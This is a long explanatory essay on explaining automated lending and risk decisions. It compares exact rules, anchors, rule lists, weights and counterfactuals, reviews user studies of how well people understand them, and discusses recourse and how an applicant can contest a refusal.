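The same premise is false for a single decision. "Late payment and new job, so refused" omits two of the bank's four features but has no exceptions, because it covers only one applicant. The claim therefore applies much less to short reasons for one outcome than to short accounts of a model's whole behaviour.

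The second premise depends on what counts as a condition. A test like TREPAN's, such as "at least two of these four marks", uses every feature in a single condition. The first premise, an empirical claim, is the one that opponents of black boxes dispute.

### A model that no short rule fits

For some models, even a single decision has no short reason. Suppose a lender records the same four facts as the bank and refuses applicants with an odd number of yeses. Our applicant has three, so the lender refuses her. The rule "if late payment, new job and low income, then refuse" covers her profile and the one that differs only in having heavy debt. An applicant with that second profile has four yeses and gets the loan, so the rule is right for only half the profiles it covers.

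Any rule that omits a fact, even one with three of the four conditions, is likewise no better than a coin toss. The profiles it covers form pairs that differ only in that fact, so one profile in each pair has an odd number of yeses and the other an even number. An exact account takes eight rules with four conditions each. For 20 facts, it would take 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each.

Mathematicians call this function parity. It can be described briefly in ordinary language, "refuse if the number of yeses is odd", so the difficulty comes from the if-then format as much as from the model. A lender is unlikely to use it, because a second bad mark would turn a refusal into an approval. Sensible credit models rarely behave like that, but they can still need long rules. A lender that refused anyone with at least 11 of 20 bad marks would need 167,960 refusal rules to describe its policy exactly,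 and the shortest exact reason for any refusal would have 11 conditions.

An anchor search for the eccentric lender would have to keep all four facts. The resulting rule would be 100 percent precise but cover only 1 profile in 16, and with 20 facts it would cover fewer than one in a million. Because the search requires precision, a difficult model makes the rules longer and narrower instead of less accurate. Precision, length and coverage have to be balanced, and reporting only one or two of them can make almost any method look good. The trade-off is milder in ordinary data. In the test that compared anchors with ReasonX on income records, the stricter threshold raised the anchors' precision by about four points, but added roughly one condition and reduced their coverage by about a quarter.

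### Letting the rules decide

A bank can avoid the fidelity problem by using the rules themselves to make its decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use rules or other models that people can read.

Her first argument is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person who receives it may not know whether her case is one of those. This is a strong argument against relying on summaries of whole models. It is too broad for single decisions, because the exact rule in the bank's letter is correct but not equivalent to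 the formula.

Her second argument is that readable models are often just as accurate. The main example is COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. CORELS, the program that builds ordered lists of rules, produced this one from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
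3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. A defendant can check the list in seconds, and a typing error is less likely to affect him. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of questionnaires with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 percent of those with three.

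CORELS finds such lists by minimising the same kind of total as before, but it counts errors in predicting what really happened instead of disagreements with another model. If λ is 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Older programs add whichever condition looks best at each step, and may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would do. CORELS uses mathematical bounds to discard huge numbers of lists without examining them, and it proved within a minute that no list scored better on the Florida data.

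A readable model can still be objectionable. This model predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence. But anyone can see that rule and argue about it, which is a large part of Rudin's case for such models. She points out that many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so they cannot tell how to take it into account.

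### Why accurate simple models might be common

Rudin also gives a reason to expect simple models to predict well. For any finite set of records, many models are about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. For example, the bank's past loans might not show whether a late payment should count exactly twice as much as a new job, so a formula with rounder numbers or a few rules could predict repayment equally well. An accurate simple model is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

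Equally accurate models can also treat individuals differently. If the bank replaced its model with the rule "refuse anyone with a late payment or heavy debt", the rule would describe its decisions exactly. But wherever the rule had misdescribed the old model, the decision itself would now change, and the bank would start refusing people who have only one of those two marks against them.

Rudin acknowledges that companies make money from secret models and have little reason to replace them. She suggests a law that forbids black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that regulators could see how much accuracy the black box adds.

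### How much accuracy readable models lose

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments, and she has good examples there. In FICO's 2018 competition on credit data, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

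In a recent lending study, however, the simpler model was less accurate. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. He measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid. The AUC was 0.734 for a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and 0.792 for a neural network. In 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a customer who repaid, the network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly. The lower accuracy would hurt both a lender that insists on the simpler model and the reliable customers it would turn away.

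Decisions were somewhat less unequal under the simpler model. The disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions was 67 percent of the other applicants' rate under the logistic regression and 58 percent under the network. But training designed to reduce the gap raised this figure to 84 percent with an AUC of 0.765, still higher than the plain logistic regression's. Alcarva's study covers one lender and does not test rule lists. It also fits the logistic regression only once, whereas Rudin recommends repeatedly refining the data and the model. The study does show that a lender cannot assume a readable model will predict as accurately as a less readable one.

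Readable models probably lose the most accuracy when the data consist of thousands of small records of behaviour, such as individual card payments or website visits. Ramon and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 behavioural datasets in which a great many features contributed to the predictions, and other studies in which using fewer features made predictions worse. Lenders increasingly have access to this kind of data, so examples with ten or twenty tidy features do not settle how much accuracy readable models lose.

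### Readable models and superfluous reasons

Reading a reason off a simple model can also mislead. In a decision tree, the obvious reason for an outcome is the path to it. For our applicant, the bank's tree checks for late payments, then heavy debt, then a new job. Her path is "late payment, no heavy debt, new job, so refused". This reason is true and has no exceptions, but the condition "no heavy debt" is unnecessary.

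Marques-Silva shows that paths in decision trees commonly contain unnecessary conditions. In one published tree, which an algorithm had optimised for accuracy and size, six of the eight paths contained them, and on the worst path three of the five conditions were unnecessary. In theory, a path can test every feature when a single one determines the outcome. He concludes that people should explain decision trees instead of treating them as explanations.

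Ordered lists can have the opposite fault as well. In another of his examples, the line that decides a case has three conditions, one of which is superfluous because a later line would give the same outcome without it. The three conditions are also not enough, because the reader has to add a fact that rules out an earlier line with a different outcome.

The recidivism list partly avoids this problem because its first three lines all predict an arrest. "More than three prior offences" is therefore a sufficient reason for that prediction, whatever the person's age. Predictions of no arrest are harder to explain because the last line has no conditions. A 30-year-old with one prior offence would have to work out that being over 23 and having at most three priors rules out every line above.

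Marques-Silva concedes that superfluous conditions do not make a reason false and that some people may not mind them in small trees. But he argues that anyone who tolerates them could equally accept the applicant's whole file as an explanation. This is a good objection to copying paths into letters, but a weaker one to using readable models, because a program can remove superfluous conditions from a tree's path quickly and with certainty.

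A lender could also choose a format that avoids most of the problem. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of a set of rules applies, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a short credit history and at least one bad trade". Even if the model contained hundreds of rules, the customer would need to see only one that applied to her, and no other fact in her file could overturn the refusal. The imaginary bank could do this with its five pairs, none of which contains an unnecessary condition. But two of them fit our applicant, so the bank would still have to choose between them or send both.

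## Whether rules help people predict what a system will do

Even a short rule with no exceptions and no unnecessary conditions may not help its reader predict the bank's other decisions. Researchers test this with simulation tasks, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In forward simulation, a person sees a case and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the output for one case and predicts the output for a changed version of it. Some researchers make the counterfactual task harder by asking the person to find a change that alters the output.

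The letter "late payment and new job, so we refused" helps our applicant with the forward task of predicting the decision in her brother's case, since he also has a late payment and a new job. It helps much less with the counterfactual task, because she can't tell from it that removing the late payment would get her approved but removing the new job would not.

A high score on the forward task shows that someone can predict the system's outputs, but a person can score fairly well with little understanding. Someone who predicted a refusal for all 16 profiles would be right about 10 of them. Success on the counterfactual task is better evidence of understanding, because it requires some idea of which facts matter and how much they would have to change. Neither task tests whether the person could judge the bank's reasons. Most developers of explanation methods run no such test. *Your Model Is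 Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 22 percent of explanation tools came with a user study that measured comprehension.

### Anchors and the option of not answering

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME's weights in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first looked at ten of a classifier's predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the classifier's output for ten new people. They were asked to answer only if they were very confident, and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other, so each method had about 13 users per dataset.

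In these results, precision is the share of the students' answers that were right. The last column is a rough estimate of their accuracy if they had guessed whenever they chose "I don't know" and got half of those guesses right:

| Data and explanations seen | Precision | Cases answered | Seconds per prediction | Accuracy with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 54% |
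| Income, one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 66% |
| Income, one anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 72% |
| Income, two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 81% |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 73% |
| Rearrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 71% |
| Rearrest, one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 77% |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 62% |
| Rearrest, two from LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 64% |
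| Rearrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 71% |

After seeing one anchor on the income data, the students made no mistakes, but they answered fewer than half as many cases as with LIME. After two explanations, anchors no longer had an advantage in precision. On the rearrest data, there was no difference after one explanation and a large advantage for anchors after two. The only consistent benefit of anchors was that the students answered faster.

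For every 100 people in the income data, students without explanations made about 44 correct predictions and 36 wrong ones. With one anchor, they made 43 correct predictions and no wrong ones. So the anchor mainly helped them recognize when not to predict. That is useful to our applicant, who should not use her letter to predict the outcome for a friend with heavy debt and no late payment, but it doesn't help her predict that outcome. If the students had had to guess instead of abstaining, they would have done better with anchors in two of the four comparisons and with LIME in the other two.

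### Tests that require an answer

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) changed two features of this design. Participants had to answer every question, and the researchers chose cases so that the model was right on half of them, so nobody could do well by guessing a person's true income instead of the model's output. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers in 39 tests. Everyone made predictions on the same cases before and after seeing explanations.

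On the income data, accuracy started at about 71 percent. It rose by 11 points with LIME and by 5 points with anchors, but only the LIME increase was statistically significant. On film reviews, neither method raised accuracy by more than 2 points. When Hase and Bansal pooled both kinds of data, anchors added 1 point on the forward task and 6 on the counterfactual task, but neither increase was significant.

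These results show that the advantage anchors had in 2018 did not carry over to a test in which people had to answer. The 95 percent margin of error on the income data was almost 9 points either way for both weights and rules, so the gap between them could easily be chance and doesn't show that weights are better.

A general weakness of anchors is that they don't show what the model will do when one of their facts is missing, which readers need to know to answer a counterfactual question. In one of the counterfactual questions, the model had classified the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The changed sentence had "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied and readers could not use it to predict the model's answer.

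### Insulin advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, used two experiments with 45 people each to test understanding separately from persuasion. The participants were Dutch adults without diabetes who imagined having it. An invented system told them to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. One of three groups received rules, such as one comparing the advice for a temperature below 10 degrees with the advice for a temperature above 30. The second group received two similar past situations as examples, and the third received no explanation.

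The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, the participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor than either of the other groups, but they were not significantly better at predicting the advice. Several people said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

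People who had seen rules also thought they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation. Across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

In the second experiment, the system was right only two thirds of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during practice. They then chose the doses themselves while seeing the system's advice. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct doses. This suggests a risk of over-reliance, which means following a system even when it is wrong.

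The evidence for over-reliance is weaker for rules than for examples. The difference between rules and no explanation was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded one person in the rules group who followed the advice a third of the time. With about 15 people in each group, excluding one can change whether a difference is significant.

### A larger test of rules and weights

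*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It used two datasets with six features each, one on mushroom edibility and one on wine quality. A small neural network classified the cases, and the researchers explained it with either a decision tree or a table of weights. They labelled the outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not rely on what they knew about mushrooms. Both explanations were global surrogates, which approximate the whole network, rather than rules for single cases.

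The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud. Students doing the forward task with a tree followed the branches from the top, comparing each feature with its threshold. With weights, some multiplied and added approximately, while others skipped the arithmetic and relied on impressions, for example that a high width suggests Type 1.

On the counterfactual task, students had to change one feature by as little as possible to alter the output. Some students who were given weights worked backwards. For example, one needed to lower a total of 290, saw that height had a weight of 90, and concluded that height had to fall by "3 point something". Students who were given trees usually moved a feature across the threshold at the top or bottom of the tree. With either explanation, some students simply repeated a change they had made before.

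In the main experiment, 340 people recruited through the online platform Prolific completed more than 27,000 trials. Each person answered 40 forward and 40 counterfactual questions using an explanation in the form of a tree, weights or a mixture of the two. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in others. The explanation agreed with the network on 90 percent of cases, so someone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90 percent on the forward task, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

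With the tree in view, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine. From memory, they were correct 63.9 percent of the time for each. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. People predicted better with the tree than with the weights on mushrooms when the explanation was visible (78.7 versus 65.6 percent), but better with the weights on wine when working from memory (72.3 versus 63.9 percent).

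Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shape of the data. A table of weights suits the wine data, where features tend to raise or lower the score steadily. The relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, so a feature's effect can depend on its range or on other features, and a tree can represent this with separate branches. This explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. The imaginary bank's formula is a sum of points, so by this reasoning its applicants might learn more from the points than from the five exact rules for refusal.

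Memory probably matters more for a loan officer, who might learn a rule and then handle many files, than for an applicant, who can reread her letter.

### Finding a change that works

People did worse on the counterfactual task. For wine, their changes altered the network's output in 43.6 percent of trials with weights and 26.8 percent with trees. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the explanations. Part of the drop from the forward task is unsurprising, because guessing correctly is harder when a person has to pick one of six features and an amount instead of one of two outcomes. But in their experiments on rule length, Lage and colleagues also found that questions about a changed fact were harder, even though people did not have to find the change themselves.

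The trees' sharp thresholds may have made people do worse. People shown trees made smaller changes than people shown weights, probably because they remembered a threshold and moved the feature just past it. As with LORE's counterfactual rules, a change that flips the tree's prediction may not flip the prediction of the model it imitates.

To work out why people made these choices, the researchers built a computer model of a participant that forgets, makes random errors and chooses among the strategies heard in the interviews. It values each strategy as

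chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time,

where γ is the value the person puts on a second of time. If a second is worth one percentage point of accuracy, for example, a strategy that takes two seconds longer must be more than two points more accurate to be worthwhile. The computer model estimated that following the tree for wine took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for judging by impressions of the weights. This could explain why simulated people who had seen both explanations preferred the tree, although it was slightly less accurate.

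The computer model also suggests that people with trees repeated an earlier change, the least successful strategy, in about 43 percent of counterfactual trials. That figure is an inference, since nobody asked the 340 participants how they reached their answers. The model reproduced the average scores closely on the forward task and less closely on the counterfactual one, but the researchers had fitted it to the same people's answers. They recommend the model for planning experiments and say tests with real users remain essential.

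### Deciding on loans with an explanation in hand

A person can use an explanation to judge whether a system is right, rather than to predict what it will do. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, tested this in process monitoring, which means forecasting how a business process will end. They asked 179 people to accept or reject four loan applications based on records from a Dutch financial institution. The system's prediction was right for two and wrong for two. Participants decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation, which was an anchor, a counterfactual or a set of weights from LIME.

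The researchers told half of the participants that the system was 96 percent accurate and the other half that it was 63 percent accurate. These are the average numbers of correct decisions out of four:

| Explanation | Told 96%: before | Told 96%: after | Told 63%: before | Told 63%: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.14 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| Anchor | 2.27 | 2.23 | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 | 2.39 | 2.84 |

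Anchors got the highest ratings for satisfaction and simplicity but did not significantly change how often people agreed with the system, how many decisions they got right or how confident they were. Counterfactuals got the lowest ratings but were the only explanations that significantly improved decisions. Weights made people agree with the system less often.

Always agreeing with the system would have produced exactly two correct decisions, so most of these averages are not impressive. On average, participants agreed with it on more than three of the four applications, so they accepted some of its mistakes. Before seeing any explanation, participants who believed the system was 96 percent accurate made fewer correct decisions than those who believed it was 63 percent accurate. Chae and colleagues suggest that the first group trusted the system too readily. But that group did not agree with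 it significantly more often, so excessive trust may not fully account for the difference.

Four applications is a small number, and the researchers had added invented details such as income and credit score, half of them random, so common sense about lending may have misled people. Still, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found something similar when 288 people each decided eight loan requests. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, but counterfactuals improved the accuracy of their decisions and made them rely more on the system when it was right.

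### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure success. Ribeiro and colleagues rewarded people for knowing when a rule did not apply, while Hase and Bansal required them to answer even then. An anchor that applies to few people can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Two measures of understanding can also produce different results within one experiment, as when Van der Waa and colleagues found that rules helped people name the decisive factor but not predict the advice.

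The explanations also differed in what they covered. An anchor or an insulin rule describes part of a model's behaviour, and the reader has to work out the rest. The trees in *Rules or Weights?* gave an answer for every case, so people could use them to make predictions as long as the trees were in view. The shape of the data and the need to remember the explanation also affected the results. A bank that wanted evidence for its own letters would have to test the same kind of rule, for the same kind of question, on its own model.

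### Liking, following and understanding

A lender can easily measure whether customers like its letters, but the experiments give little support for treating that as a measure of whether they understand them. Of Ribeiro and colleagues' 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, although anchors were not consistently more precise. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. If the lender in the process-monitoring study had chosen its explanations by satisfaction, it would have chosen anchors over counterfactuals, even though the counterfactuals helped people more.

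Understanding a model can reduce people's trust in it, and should if the model is bad. In studies by Kaufman and colleagues, 818 non-experts saw loan decisions explained by anchors and other methods. The better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them, largely because they noticed the bias. Choosing explanations because they increase trust could therefore favour ones that hide bias, like those in the bail experiment.

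Following a system is also a poor sign that a person understands it, because following it is only useful when the system is right. Our applicant could like her letter, act on it by staying in her job, and be refused again.

### What students and paid volunteers can show

Most of these participants had advantages that a refused applicant lacks. Hase and Bansal recruited students with technical training because the explanations involved probabilities. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly half of everyone who took it, but a bank cannot exclude customers who misunderstand its letters. The participants also practised, and many received feedback, whereas an applicant usually gets one letter about one decision. If trained students cannot make good predictions from a rule, untrained applicants probably won't do better.

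An applicant who has just been refused a flat or a loan has a stronger motive to read an explanation carefully than a paid volunteer does, and might read every word. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in an explanation of a prediction about whether a student would drop out of university. Of the paid volunteers who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the instruction. The system had agreed with their first choice in all of these cases, so they had little reason to read on. The explanations were lists of important features, not rules, but the same inattention could make a good rule look useless in an online experiment.

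Using language models as test subjects would make such experiments cheaper, but it would not show how applicants read explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can make predictions without using the explanation. A model that predicts the bank's decision from the applicant's file alone would score well even if the letter were useless to her.

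## Using a rule to change or challenge a decision

Suppose our applicant treats the bank's letter, "late payment and new job, so we refused", as advice and waits until her job no longer counts as new. The bank will refuse her again because of her late payment and low income. It would approve her without the late payment, even if her job and income stayed the same, but she cannot undo that payment record.

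### Every reason has to go

A sufficient condition explains why a denial was guaranteed, but not how to reverse it. To get approval, the applicant has to change at least one fact in every sufficient condition for denial that is true of her. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the smallest sets of changes that do this are the contrastive explanations.

Our applicant has two sufficient conditions to break, but some people have hundreds. For example, an applicant might have 14 bad marks at the lender that refuses anyone with at least 11 of 20. Any 11 of her marks are a sufficient condition for refusal, so she has 364 conditions to break. Clearing one mark leaves 78 of them, clearing two leaves 12, and clearing three leaves one, which is still enough for the lender to refuse her.

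As long as the conditions of an exact rule for a refusal hold, changing anything else cannot reverse the decision. Our applicant can therefore tell from her letter that a higher income alone would not help. She could not infer this from an anchor, because an anchor allows exceptions and she might be able to become one.

To learn what would work, she needs an exact rule for approval. "If no heavy debt, no new job and no low income, then approve" has no exceptions at this bank, so she can rely on it despite her late payment. She can also see from it that she should avoid taking on heavy debt in the meantime. Advice that lists only the necessary changes omits such warnings. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a woman who changes jobs while trying to raise her income and reduce her debt, because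 nobody told her that length of employment counts.

### Features and actions

A person who acts on an explanation may change several features at once, including some the explanation doesn't list. Suppose the bank had sent our applicant its other true letter, about her late payment and low income. If she moves to a better-paid job, her income is no longer low, but her job is still new, so she scores 3 and the bank refuses her. If she stays in her current job until she gets a raise, she may lose both the low-income and new-job marks, and then she gets the loan.

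The time an action takes matters too. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job six months longer. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well just stay in the job. They add that in some models, increasing a feature does not always improve the outcome. For example, a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant could stay too long.

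*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures how useful each feature is for recourse. A feature's score is the share of feasible changes to it that would bring approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always brings approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

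Cheon and colleagues compared these scores with SHAP, which lenders commonly use to choose the reasons they give. For one person in a credit dataset, each of the four features that SHAP ranked highest either could not be changed or would not have helped if changed. A different income or number of credit lines would have led to approval, but neither feature was among the four. They call such explanations "reasons without recourse".

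These scores can miss changes that only help in combination. Every feature scores 0 for our applicant, although she could get the loan if she had both a settled job and a higher income. Cheon and colleagues recognise that every feature can score 0 either because no change will help or because only a combination will, and they suggest warning people in the second group.

### Advice that expires

Even good advice can fail if the lender changes its model before the applicant returns. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) points out that improving a debt-to-income ratio can take months, and in that time inflation, interest rates or an updated classifier can make the advice useless or even harmful. Suppose our applicant spends a year getting a settled job and a higher income, but the bank meanwhile lowers its threshold for refusal from 3 to 2, so that her late payment alone is now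 enough for a refusal.

Competition can have the same effect even if the model does not change. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers lenders or employers that can accept only a limited number of applicants. If several people follow the same advice and a stronger newcomer applies, one of them will be rejected despite having made every recommended change.

Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender must approve an applicant who makes the changes. An exact rule for approval could serve the same purpose, and it would also state which facts the applicant must keep the same. The lender would bear the risk of the economy worsening in the meantime, so it would probably want the promise to have an expiry date.

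### People who cannot get approval

Some people who are refused can do nothing to get approved. Cheon and colleagues give a small example in which a lender predicts repayment from whether someone is 60 or over and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate model for their data approves only younger people with that much in savings. It refuses all 70 of the older people, including 20 who repaid, and none of them can change the decision because they cannot change their age.

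Exact methods can detect when nothing an applicant can change would get her approved. A program can hold fixed every fact that she cannot change and use a solver to check whether any profile with those facts gets approval. If none does, those facts are a sufficient condition for refusal and she has no recourse. Even if one does, somebody still has to check that she could reach it. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) calls this kind of check recourse verification and proposes using it to flag models before lenders deploy them.

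Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who have no way to get approved and notifying developers or regulators instead. That makes sense if explanations are only meant to help people change the outcome. But Barocas and colleagues note that a person may most need to know about the features she can't change, since advice about easily changed features could conceal a decision that depended on her race. If the lender refuses a 62-year-old because of her age, she can't change her age, but she has strong grounds to contest the lender's use of it.

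### Four ways a decision can be wrong

Recourse takes the decision as correct, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that it was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge mistakes by the lender's own aims, which are to lend to people who will repay and to accept a chosen level of risk. They distinguish four levels, from the strongest ground for reversing a refusal to the weakest:

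| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true facts meet its standard of risk |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank makes an epistemic error about someone with similar facts |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misjudges the chance of repayment for someone with similar facts |

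Suppose the bank lends to anyone with more than a 90 percent chance of repaying. If 93 percent of people with the same facts as our applicant repay but the model estimates 85 percent, her refusal is epistemically wrong, even if she would have defaulted. If the true figure is 85 percent and she would have repaid, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively wrong. The two weakest levels concern other people, so proving an error at those levels doesn't show whether the bank was right about her.

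### What a clash with an anchor proves

An applicant might notice that the anchor for her refusal contradicts common sense. Suppose she believes, correctly, that anyone with substantial savings should get a loan. Of 400 similar applicants who fit the anchor, 100 have substantial savings. The anchor has a precision of 95 percent, so the classifier approves only 20 of the 400. Even if all 20 have substantial savings, it wrongly refuses the other 80 savers.

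Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the classifier is wrong about at least one similar case if the share of similar cases that fit both the anchor and a correct intuition is larger than the share of exceptions the anchor allows. In the example, the shares are 10 percent and 5 percent, so the condition is met. Their proof shows that a smaller overlap would also be enough, since any overlap above 2 percent (5 percent of the 400 in 1,000) guarantees an error.

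The theorem can show that the classifier misjudged somebody, but not whom. Suppose people with a late payment and a new job are in fact good risks if they have a decent income and no heavy debt. This conflicts with the imaginary bank's rule "if late payment and new job, then refuse", so the bank is wrong about somebody. But our applicant has a low income, so the mistake concerns someone else, and her own refusal may be correct.

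The paper's counterexample uses a single feature, the true chance of repayment, which runs from 0 to 1. The right policy is to approve everyone at 0.5 or above, but the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. For a person at 0.55, the anchor "between 0.25 and 0.75, so approve" has no exceptions. This rule conflicts with the correct intuition that anyone below 0.5 should be refused. Although the model is wrong to approve a person at 0.49, it is right to approve the person at 0.55.

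The counterexample depends on that person not fitting the intuition. Someone who did fit a correct intuition but got the opposite outcome could prove the bank's decision about her wrong without the anchor, because the outcome itself contradicts the intuition. The anchor could still show her which facts the bank had allowed to outweigh those in her favor.

Counterfactuals have the same limit. In German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. At least one of these decisions is evidently wrong, but it could be the approval, so the counterfactual doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake.

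### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among models that the bank had equal reason to choose. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse our applicant and 30 approve her. If she deserves approval, a model picked at random has a 70 percent chance of being wrong about her. If she deserves refusal, it has a 30 percent chance. The chance of an error is therefore at least

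min(share that approve, share that refuse),

which is 30 percent here. This minimum can never exceed one half, so it cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It also describes the bank's way of picking a model, before anyone knows which model it picked. Once the bank has refused her, 30 percent is not the probability that the refusal is wrong. If she deserves refusal, the decision is right however many other models disagree.

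An even split is still a good reason for a person to review the file, since the decision was then close to a coin toss. But the bank would have to train the extra models and decide which ones count as equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random, without regard to the applicant's facts, which would at least stop the bank from picking models that all refuse her.

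### Wrong data

False data can give an applicant a much stronger case. If her true facts would have led the same model to approve her, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. But not every false entry matters. These are the possible errors in our applicant's file:

| False entry | In the bank's letter? | Score after correction | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | Yes | 2 | Approve |
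| New job | Yes | 3 | Refuse |
| Low income | No | 3 | Refuse |
| New job and low income | Only the new job | 2 | Approve |

If the late payment belongs to somebody else, she can use the letter to challenge the decision successfully. If the new job is the mistake, proving it won't get her the loan, because the late payment and low income remain. The correction is still worth making, because a higher income alone would then be enough for approval.

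Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that explanations are an efficient way to find errors in people's records. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a mistake in her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the mistake, but the bank might send her a different one. They recommend showing people their records instead and asking whether the information is correct.

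Exact rules are better than counterfactuals for checking whether an error caused a decision. If correcting one entry would reverse the decision, every exact rule for it must include that entry. Otherwise the rule would still hold after the correction, and the outcome would stay the same. If reversing the decision takes several corrections, the rule must include at least one of the corrected entries. So an applicant who finds that every fact in an exact rule is true knows that no error elsewhere in her file could have caused the refusal.

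Anchors offer no such assurance. In the poor district described earlier, an applicant with only a late payment and a low income receives the anchor "if late payment, then refuse". If the low income is a clerical error, correcting it would get her the loan, but the anchor omits income. She would see the mistake if the bank showed her the whole record, so Huang and Grote's advice is sound for any bank that sends rules with exceptions.

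### Facts the model never considered

An applicant may also have relevant facts that the model does not use. Freiesleben and colleagues compare her to a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and handwritten notes. They argue that a decision should consider all the available evidence, and they support this with a theorem that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided predictions are as good as the available features allow.

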